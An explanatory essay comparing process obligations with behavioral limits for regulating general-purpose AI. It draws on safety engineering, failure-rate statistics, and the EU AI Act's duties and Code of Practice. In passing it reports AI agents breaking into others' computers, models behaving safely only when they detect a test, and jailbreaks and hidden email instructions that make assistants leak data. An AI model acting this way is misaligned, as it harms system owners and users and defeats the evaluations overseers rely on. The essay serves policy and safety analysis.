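# Process obligations in place of behavioral safety limits for general-purpose AI

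## What a safety rule for AI can require

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) mostly regulate the companies that develop it. The European Union's AI Act requires these companies to assess and reduce severe risks from their models and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires them to publish their plan for assessing catastrophic risk. These are process obligations, which require a company to carry out an activity, such as assessing or documenting a risk, whatever the result. A behavioral limit is a rule on what an AI model or system must or must not do, and the AI's own conduct can breach it. Few laws on general-purpose AI contain such limits. Regulators have relied on process obligations instead, and it is an open question how far these can achieve what behavioral limits would.

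### One model, many products

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, whereas older AI typically performed one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Nobody writes the model's behavior as a list of instructions, as a programmer would for ordinary software.

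An AI model is one component of the products built on it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A different company can pay for access to a model and build a customer service chatbot on it. Other products are AI agents, which add software that lets the model plan, pursue a goal and act, for instance by running commands on a computer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it makes sense for many firms to build on the models of a few. A rule for the model applies to everything built on it, including products conceived after the rule was passed, while a rule for one use, such as credit scoring, applies only to products sold for that use.

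### One hazard, three rules

A safety rule can apply to the model's behavior, a measured result or the developer's process. Suppose the hazard is an AI agent entering another organization's computers without permission, as happened in 2026. The wordings below are illustrations that no legislature has enacted in this form.

| The rule attaches to | Possible wording | What counts as a breach | What would prove it |
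|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior (behavioral limit) | An AI agent must not enter a computer system without the authorization of the system's owner. | One unauthorized entry | Access logs from the system, the agent's activity record, the terms of any authorization |
| Result (required result) | In a test that the regulator prescribes, an agent must attempt unauthorized entry in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. | A rate at or above the ceiling, even if the agent has never entered a real system | Test results, and proof that the tester kept to the protocol |
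| Process (process obligation) | The developer must assess the risk that its agents will enter systems without authorization, document the assessment and take measures against the risk. | A missing or careless assessment, or measures that exist only on paper | The developer's files and internal messages, expert opinion on what a competent assessment contains |

The behavioral limit is the easiest of these to state, and a breach of it is probably the easiest to prove, because much of the evidence lies with the victim, outside the developer's control. Most disputes would be over authorization, as when a security firm has a client's consent to attack one server and strays onto another. Because a fine has to fall on a person or a company, the legislator must also choose between the developer of the model, the firm that built the agent and the customer who set it to work, and decide whether any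 of them can plead reasonable care.

Regulatory scholars call a required result a performance standard. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) defines this kind of regulation as one that specifies the results a provider must achieve and leaves the means to the provider. Such results are hard to measure. If an agent's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would complete a test of *n* independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches about 30,000. Even 30,000 clean tasks support a conclusion only about tasks like those in the test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts this with car safety. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a physical theory of what determines the outcome. No comparable theory connects an AI model's score on a benchmark,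 a standard test, with its behavior in daily use. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a clean score even weaker evidence. These objections apply mostly to clean results. An agent that breaks into systems during a test has shown that it can and will do so under some conditions, and a regulator could act on that without a theory.

Process rules are called management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied them in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and found that they leave considerable ambiguity about what counts as "good management". This matters because whether a developer is in breach depends on that definition. A developer that assesses the risk carefully and adopts sensible controls has probably complied, even if its agent breaks into a hospital's network.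 A rival that assesses nothing is in breach, even if its agents happen to behave all year. Both verdicts are correct because the rule governs the assessment. In practice, the line between process and outcome rules can blur. A duty to "take measures against the risk" implies some reduction in the risk, so compliance then depends on how much reduction is enough and who decides.

The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes another way to classify rules. A committee of the US National Academies sorted them by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they target one link in a chain of causes (micro) or the larger problem (macro). In a presentation of the scheme, Coglianese gives "Engage in threat and risk analysis" as an example of a macro-means rule and "Avoid a transportation accident" as an example of a macro-ends rule. A process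 obligation is a macro-means rule. The behavioral limit and the required result in the table both command ends, but the limit counts every event, while the required result measures a rate under test conditions. The committee was considering pipelines and offshore drilling, where the regulated equipment does not select its own actions. An AI agent does, so a legislator can write for it the kind of prohibition that otherwise applies to people.

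### Safety constraints and the hierarchy that enforces them

Safety engineers arrived at something close to the behavioral limit through different reasoning. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson objected to the usual explanation of an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a mistaken operator. A complex system can fail even when every part meets its specification. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software interpreted sensor noise as a sign that the craft had reached the surface, and so did not control the descent. Leveson concluded that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Similarly, an AI model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it has a company's passwords and a command line.

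The basic unit of Leveson's theory, STAMP, is the safety constraint, a condition on the system's behavior that must hold to prevent an accident. One example is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. Cooling water had to flow into the reactor's condenser whenever catalyst flowed into the reactor. This constraint required the software to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to derive safety constraints from hazards. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and the analyst inverts it to get a constraint. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". A further constraint covers the case where the hazard occurs anyway, requiring that someone or something detect the violation and prevent a collision. The same method works for the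 AI agent. If the hazard is an agent working inside a system without its owner's authorization, the constraint is that agents must work only inside systems whose owners have authorized them, and the fallback is that somebody must notice any other entry and end it before it does harm. The constraint is nearly identical in wording to the behavioral limit from the table, but it does not have the force of law.

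Leveson describes a hierarchy of controllers for enforcing constraints. Automated controllers and human operators act on the physical process at the bottom. Project managers are above them, followed by company management, then regulators, courts and insurers, and finally the legislature. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and receives feedback on how well those constraints hold. Every controller needs a goal, the power to affect the system it controls, a model of how that system works and a way to observe its current state.

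The agent's lowest controller might be a filter that blocks network connections to any address outside an approved list. A team in the company decides what goes on the list. Management decides how much autonomy the agent gets and how many people watch it, and a regulator supervises management. AI can also be a controller. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists agents as possible controllers, alongside people, teams and computer programs.

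The feedback that safety controls depend on can easily fail. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move, and their instruments indicated that it had moved when it had not. The wiring detected only that power had reached the valve, not the valve's position. A regulator who receives a developer's risk assessment may be in a similar situation. The assessment is evidence that the company has ordered a control, but the regulator needs another source of information about the agent's behavior to learn whether the control works.

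The theory may not carry over to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists this among the open questions, because developers often specify AI systems inductively, through examples, whereas older software followed written procedures. The reactor's programmers could put the order of the valves into the code and check that it was there. A developer who trains a model to stay inside authorized systems cannot point to a line of code that keeps it there. The difficulty is smaller for the controls around the model, because a control such as a network filter is ordinary software that an engineer can inspect.

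### Who writes the constraint

In Leveson's hierarchy, a law that requires a process changes who writes the specific safety constraints. Her example is a government that requires a hazard analysis while the system's designers control how the analysis identifies those constraints. Somebody still has to decide that agents must stay inside authorized systems, what authorization means and whether any rate of failure is tolerable. The legislature makes at least the first of these decisions when it sets a behavioral limit, whereas a process obligation leaves the developer to write the constraint. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in *Management-Based Regulation*, an earlier version of their study, say that such regulation shifts policy discretion from the government regulator to the regulated firm.

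There is a respectable engineering case for replacing behavioral limits with process obligations. Standards can take years to write or change, and Leveson notes that a common remedy for such delays is to delegate control to lower levels, which get their information sooner. But she says that whoever delegates must explicitly state the values that should guide the lower level's decisions, communicate them effectively, and receive feedback on the outcome. Investigators partly attributed several aerospace accidents to a badly managed change of this kind, from direct oversight to looser supervision by objectives. So a process obligation can replace a behavioral limit only where the developer writes a strict enough constraint, makes someone responsible for enforcing it, and lets the regulator see whether it holds, and producing every required document does not guarantee any of these.

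In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined leading developers' published safety frameworks, company reports and the relevant law into a description of one generic developer that uses AI coding agents internally, and then examined its control loops. They found fairly detailed public information about the lower levels, including access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running an agent. They did not find who writes the policy that each of these mechanisms enforces, or who is responsible for carrying out the assessment of catastrophic risk that California law requires. They found an authority that could widen an agent's deployment but none that could narrow it.

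Carlucci and colleagues note that such people may well exist inside the companies without appearing in public documents. The finding therefore concerns what outsiders can check, which is still a serious matter for a law that delegates the writing of constraints. Their study also shows that constraints for AI can be written down now. One of their constraints requires safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. That is a start as a rule for engineers, though a court would want to know how to measure whether the safeguards meet it.

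### The EU AI Act in outline

Most of this field's vocabulary comes from the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring, but it regulates general-purpose models mainly through duties on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act sorts these models into two tiers, and providers in both must document their models and inform the firms that build on them. Under the rough threshold in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

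The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and can spread at scale. Providers in this tier must also assess and mitigate such risks. Systemic risk cannot be measured directly, so *Article 51* uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. This threshold helps determine which providers have the additional duties, but does not limit what a model may do. A provider whose model meets it must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. The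 Commission can also decide to place a model in the upper tier regardless of how much computation its training took. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the 10^25 figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises all this and has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including fines, since 2 August 2026. The Commission's announcement of that date, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers in the upper tier must address. An agent that enters a stranger's computers could fall under either heading, but the provider has to write the rule that it must stay out.

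## Why regulators chose processes over behavioral limits

The best-developed case for process obligations is a theory about what a regulator can find out, and at what cost. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and a rule can apply to any of these stages. A rule that prescribes means, such as a particular pollution filter, applies to acting. A rule that requires a result applies to output, their term for the effect on society, such as the pollution itself. Management-based regulation applies to planning.

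Governments have to pay for information, and firms can often get it more cheaply, so the best kind of rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure results and on how much firms differ from one another and change over time. If rules cost nothing to write and enforce, the choice between them would not matter, because a government could get the same outcome by prescribing means in infinite detail or by taxing every harm at its exact social cost.

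| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Prescribe means or require results | Require results |
| Results are costly to measure | Prescribe means | Require management |

When firms have similar operations, the government can work out a good method once and impose it on all of them. When it can measure results cheaply, it can leave the method to the firm. Management-based regulation is for cases where firms' operations differ and results are expensive to measure.

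Food safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples. Inspectors cannot detect microbes by looking at or smelling a carcass, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. Plants also vary enormously, and the US Food and Drug Administration observed that no two juice processors use the same ingredients, technique or facilities, even for comparable products. American regulators therefore told food companies to find the points in production where they could control contamination, and to set their own limits there. Chemical plants also fit the theory, because serious accidents are so rare that a plant without one may still be dangerous, and no laboratory test can measure how safely it handles its chemicals. The worst failures of AI models pose a similar problem.

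### The theory applied to AI

Coglianese applied this reasoning to AI in a 2023 essay in The Regulatory Review, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, since rescinded by his successor. Management-based rules suit highly varied industries in which required results are costly or hard to define, and he wrote, "These conditions apply to AI." *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the full argument for foundation models, a term that means nearly the same as general-purpose models. It compares such a model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades.

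Coglianese and Crum base their case on the variety of AI models and uses. Models differ in architecture, training and data, and a small change in any of these can alter a model's behavior, so a regulator could not realistically specify how to build one. Uses vary even more, and each brings its own problems. A chatbot that invents court cases for a lawyer needs a different remedy from one that encourages a teenager to self-harm. They conclude that management-based regulation is arguably the only strategy equipped to handle this variety.

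Coglianese and Crum restate the conclusion as a metaphor in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). A guardrail works on a road whose route is already known, while a leash allows movement in any direction but needs a person to hold it. One of their examples is a ban on using racial variables in AI models, which would not end discrimination because a model can pick up the same pattern from zip codes. This is a convincing objection to a rule about means, but it has much less force against a rule that prohibits the discriminatory result, because that rule would apply whichever variables the model used.

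In the theory, variety among firms is a reason not to prescribe means, but the only reason not to require results is the cost of measuring them. A rule that agents must not enter computer systems without authorization leaves the developer free to choose any architecture and training method, so the variety of designs is no reason to reject it. Coglianese and Crum separately object that a regulator can require results only for problems it has identified, so its rules will be incomplete. That is true, but the rules would still cover the problems they name.

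The variety among developers is also easy to overstate. The American rule on chemical process safety applies to more than 25,000 facilities, but only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and a regulator could get to know each of them well. Change over time is a stronger reason to regulate processes, since a detailed rule about training methods could be obsolete within a year.

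Another premise is that firms know more than the regulator. This is clearly true of food plants, where the staff know which step tends to go wrong. AI developers have far better access to their models than any outsider, but their models regularly surprise them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. Coglianese and Crum use such surprises to argue that regulators cannot forecast a model's problems. The surprises are also a reason not to rely on the developer's forecast, although the developer is still best placed to act when a problem appears.

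Most of the weight therefore falls on the claim that an AI model's behavior is too hard to specify and measure.

### What makes behavior hard to specify

Anderljung and colleagues set out the difficulties in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They proposed minimum standards of risk assessment, outside expert scrutiny, deployment decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. These are process obligations similar to those legislators later adopted. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies with an obvious interest in the form regulation would take. The difficulties they describe are still real, though some are stronger reasons than others to reject a behavioral limit.

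The most familiar reason is that general-purpose models have open-ended uses. A model can attempt so many tasks that Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test them all. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a model to pass orders to the kitchen. A standard for that job might specify how accurately the model must record orders. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and the original standard does not address that risk. A regulator could never finish writing a separate standard for every such use. A more general rule, such as a duty not to give false information about allergens, would still apply when the use changed, but there would be more argument about what it requires.

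Context is a harder problem, because the same text may be routine publicity when a company commissions it and disinformation when a propagandist does. An edited photograph of a person may be art if that person consented, and harassment otherwise. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the harm may depend almost entirely on facts that nobody can see while developing the model. Consent often determines whether human conduct is lawful too, but a person who enters a building can usually find out whether the owner agreed. A model may have only the user's word, so a strict rule could push developers to make models refuse many legitimate requests in order to block a few bad ones.

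Models also gain abilities after release. Customers can train a model further on their own data, connect it to search engines and other software, or find better ways to prompt it. Asking a language model to reason step by step, for example, turned out to improve its performance. Weaknesses can also surface late. Years after the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A rule about conduct handles such changes and discoveries better than one that depends on a list of known capabilities, because it applies to a break-in whether or not anybody knew beforehand that the model was capable of one. But the developer's earlier evidence of compliance may no longer apply to the product people are using.

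Finally, a developer may fully understand a rule and still be unable to make the model follow it. Anderljung and colleagues called the reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved technical problem. They described how users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around a model's training, and how an attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant to send out its owner's data. The agent break-ins of 2026 suggest that the problem is still largely unsolved. A law that required perfect compliance might then amount to a ban on releasing the model. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous capabilities, but legislators who want the products on the market need a rule that developers can satisfy.

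### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a regulator accepts that failures will occur and asks the developer to show that they are rare. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, and the same sum gives an upper bound *p* on the failure rate after a clean test of any size *n*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of seeing no failure, to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

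*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 patients in which none had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use it when a side effect did not occur in the trials.

A developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses. If one trial fails, the same conclusion requires about 4.7 million trials in total. Even that failure rate may not be very reassuring, because at 100 million uses a day it means 100 failures every day. To support a claim of less than one expected failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure. In general, a test with no failures needs three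 times as many trials as there are uses in the period for which the developer promises less than one expected failure.

Actual tests are much smaller. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a model passes all 1,000 queries in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, which at 100 million uses a day allows for up to 300,000 daily failures. The true rate could be far lower or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions that the rule of three can give a side effect nobody has observed a higher official frequency than its real one. A regulator who applied the rule to AI would similarly treat a lightly tested model as risky, which would give the developer a reason to test more.

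Three million trials are feasible for short text prompts that a program can send and grade, but much harder for agents. If each task takes an hour, the test needs over 340 years of running time, though many copies can work in parallel. Grading errors are also a problem. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check, and one that misses real failures would make an unsafe model appear safe.

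The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used three definitions: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus failures to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish. The researchers collected 9,000 outputs from each model, 100 for each of 90 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. Legislators setting a numerical ceiling would have to decide which of these failures matters. The number of trials can also mislead, because the 9,000 outputs give a good picture of how a model responds to those 90 prompts but are not independent samples of what people ask.

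Other software presents the same difficulties. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of life-critical software because they would require an impractical amount of testing. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

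Jones and colleagues offer a partial solution to the problem that deployment involves far more prompts than testing. They estimate the probability *p* that a prompt will produce a harmful output, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 500 will usually look safe in a single trial, but the estimate shows that it is riskier than other prompts. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers can then extend the line to estimate the highest scores in a much larger deployment.

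The researchers tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used only 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, forecasts of the risk from the single riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to a developer deciding what to fix before release, but they would be a weak basis for fining a company whose forecast was slightly above a legal limit, since a tenfold error could reverse the verdict.

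### When tests differ from real use

Both the rule of three and the forecasts assume that test prompts resemble the prompts people will send. If they do not, more trials will not help. Suppose one real use in 10,000 involves a jailbreak that works half the time, and the test contains no such prompt. The model could pass any number of trials and still fail 5,000 times a day at 100 million uses a day. The test would correctly measure the failure rate on ordinary prompts, but not the rate in use, which is the one relevant to the law.

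This is likely to happen because users adapt. Once someone finds a prompt that causes a failure, others can copy it, and a failure that was extremely rare in testing can become common within a week. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to adversaries who do not adapt. They suggest that developers can partly correct for the difference with data from a beta test, a trial release to a limited group, but note that this does not account for changes over time.

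The other possibility is that the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Even exact copies of real prompts would not prevent this if something else in the setting, such as an obviously fictional company, reveals the test. The rule of three assumes that each trial is drawn from the same process as daily use. A model that acts safely when it detects a test breaks that assumption, so three million clean trials would show only how it behaves in tests. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed this among the more worrying long-run possibilities. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

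Better evidence has to come from logs, complaints and incident reports from real use. But how much a lack of recorded failures shows depends on how hard people looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same warning about drugs, and advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, in how many patients and for how long.

### The case for writing some limits anyway

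These difficulties make a complete behavioral code for AI unrealistic, but hardly any area of law has a complete code. Legislators prohibit fraud without listing every possible deception, and courts ask whether a driver took reasonable care without a rule for every junction. The same is true of knives, which Coglianese and Crum compare to AI. They note that airports ban almost all knives from aircraft cabins, and that people who injure others with a knife face criminal or civil liability. Neither rule required lawmakers to list every use of a knife first.

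Coglianese and Crum note that a law can also make broad principles binding, citing Brazil's AI bill. They consider this closer to after-the-fact liability than to a required result, because nobody can measure compliance in advance. That seems right, and it means developers would learn what the rule requires partly from court rulings against them. They also warn that very strict liability could suppress useful applications along with harmful ones.

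Certifying a low failure rate before release takes three million clean trials, but proving a violation afterward doesn't, because a court can often establish a single break-in from the victim's logs. The developer still can't verify compliance beforehand, which is a reason to think carefully about penalties and defenses.

A few limits can be specific. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulation could require a chatbot to respond in a set way, for instance with details of a crisis line, when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. Some laws already contain such rules. Coglianese and Crum add that these rules are compatible with process obligations, which would still be needed for everything else. Coglianese and Lazer had allowed for this combination in 2003 by suggesting that regulators apply their conditions to each part of a problem separately. Similarly,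 the US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to manage their own hazards and also sets limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Sampling is too limited for regulators to rely on those limits alone, but they give inspectors a figure that does not come from the plant's own plan.

The theory gives a less uniform answer than Coglianese and Crum's when applied to each AI risk separately. Unauthorized entry into computers is a reasonable candidate for a behavioral limit. Subtle manipulation of users is much harder to define or detect, so a process obligation may be the best a legislature can do for that risk.

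A regulator that cannot observe whether a model is safe will also struggle to tell whether a process obligation, such as a risk assessment, made it safer. Coglianese and Lazer link the ambiguity over "good management" to the same conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum warn that without continued oversight firms may "go through the motions". Environmental regulators have long experience with such rules, but in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the results unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to make management-based strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. Those regulators have other tools because they can measure many kinds of pollution. The lack of alternatives for AI is a reason to use process obligations, but it is not evidence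 that they work.

A firm may also have reasons not to study its own operations closely. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a firm that has a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving if it does such a study. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it at any lower cost. But if there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the average payoff falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to do the study. A law can penalize firms that fail to study their risks, but the regulator then has to tell a thorough study from a perfunctory one, and the hazards that only the firm's expertise could uncover are the easiest for it to hide.

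An AI developer faces a similar choice when a more thorough test might delay a release. A behavioral limit changes that choice if the developer has to pay for each break-in, whether or not it foresaw the risk. The developer then gains by finding the problem first, as long as victims can detect the break-ins and the penalty is large enough to affect its decision.

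## The European Union's duties, step by step

Most of the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models are in two articles. Article 53 applies to every provider of such a model and mostly requires documentation and disclosure. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' notices excluding their works from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities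 or for other firms, unless their model poses systemic risk.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of models with systemic risk four more duties:

- evaluate the model with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
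- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay"
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection

All four duties are process obligations, and the article does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the duties on general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

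The EU AI Act relies on codes of practice to supply the detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office organizes the drafting and may invite providers to take part, while civil society groups, academics and other experts may support the process. The AI Office must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and contains commitments or measures, including key performance indicators "as appropriate". The drafters could have used such indicators to measure how safely models behave, but the safety chapter of the current Code has none.

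Until July 2026, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed codes together. The EU AI Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, removed the power to make a code generally valid and gave the assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission can still issue its own common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

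### What a signature changes

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, first author of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the working groups behind it, and Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was vice-chair of another.

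A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act until there is a harmonized standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, regulators presume that a provider complies with the Act only if it follows a harmonized standard. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, described this "presumption of conformity" as the benefit of signing the Code, but the Code's own objectives include the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can therefore still reject a signatory's argument that following the Code shows compliance.

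Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, also mention practical advantages: potentially fewer audits, less regulatory friction and easier information requests. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis of an earlier draft, notes that the Commission explicitly considers commitments made in codes of practice as part of the Act's enforcement structure.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs this assessment, so a non-signatory should expect officials to compare its methods with those in the Code. The non-signatory does avoid the Code's specific commitments. For example, a signatory must report a serious incident within days, while the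 Act requires a non-signatory only to report it "without undue delay".

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the most notable company to have declined. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained, just before enforcement began, how its safety work fits the Code.

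### From the framework to the risk estimate

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, each with more detailed measures.

| Commitment | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | The provider's current and planned models, known methods of managing risk | A written safety framework with acceptance criteria and planned safeguards | The provider. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy |
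| 2. Risk identification | The Code's list of risk types, incident data, information from the AI Office | A list of systemic risks, with scenarios for each | The Code names four risks. The provider decides on others |
| 3. Risk analysis | Research, expert interviews, tests of the model, monitoring after release | An estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is | The provider, partly using outside evaluators' results |
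| 4. Acceptance | The estimates, the acceptance criteria and a safety margin | A decision to proceed, restrict the model or stop | The provider |
| 5. Safety mitigations | The risks found and the planned release | Measures such as filters, training to refuse requests, or staged access | The provider |
| 6. Security mitigations | A list of the attackers to defend against | Protection against theft or unauthorized release of the model | The provider, starting from the Code's list of protections |
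| 7. Model Report | The results of the previous steps | A report to the AI Office on each model | The provider writes it. The AI Office can request more test samples |
| 8. Responsibility | The company's structure, staff and budget | Assigned roles with the resources to fill them | The provider's management |
| 9. Serious incidents | Monitoring data, user reports, news, police reports | Initial, intermediate and final incident reports | The provider judges whether its model was involved. The Code sets the deadlines |
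| 10. Documentation | Records of all the above | Files for the AI Office and sometimes a public summary | The provider selects what to publish. The AI Office can request the files |

The following example, including its tests and numbers, is invented, but it follows the steps in the Code and shows how these parts connect. A company is about to release a model that is unusually good at programming, so it has to examine the risk of cyber offence closely.

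The company starts with its safety framework, which it must approve at least two weeks before release. It sorts its models into three tiers. In the test, the model acts as an agent and tries to take over each of 40 simulated company networks, with common hacking tools and no human help.

| Tier | Share of test networks taken over | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 20% | Routine monitoring for misuse |
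| 2 | 20% to below 50% | Safeguards stop at least 95% of expert testers' attempts to get help with an attack |
| 3 | 50% or more | No general release |

The Code requires tiers of this kind for cyber offence. They must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The framework must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model in a higher tier than any it already has. Here the company expects to reach tier 3 in nine to fifteen months. But the company itself chooses the test and every number in the table.

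The next step is to identify the risks. The company cannot leave out cyber offence, because it is one of four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier for a malicious person to build.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
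- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. The company decides which of these are systemic risks of its model. It then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. In one of its cyber scenarios, a criminal group with modest skills uses the model to break into hospitals and demand a ransom.

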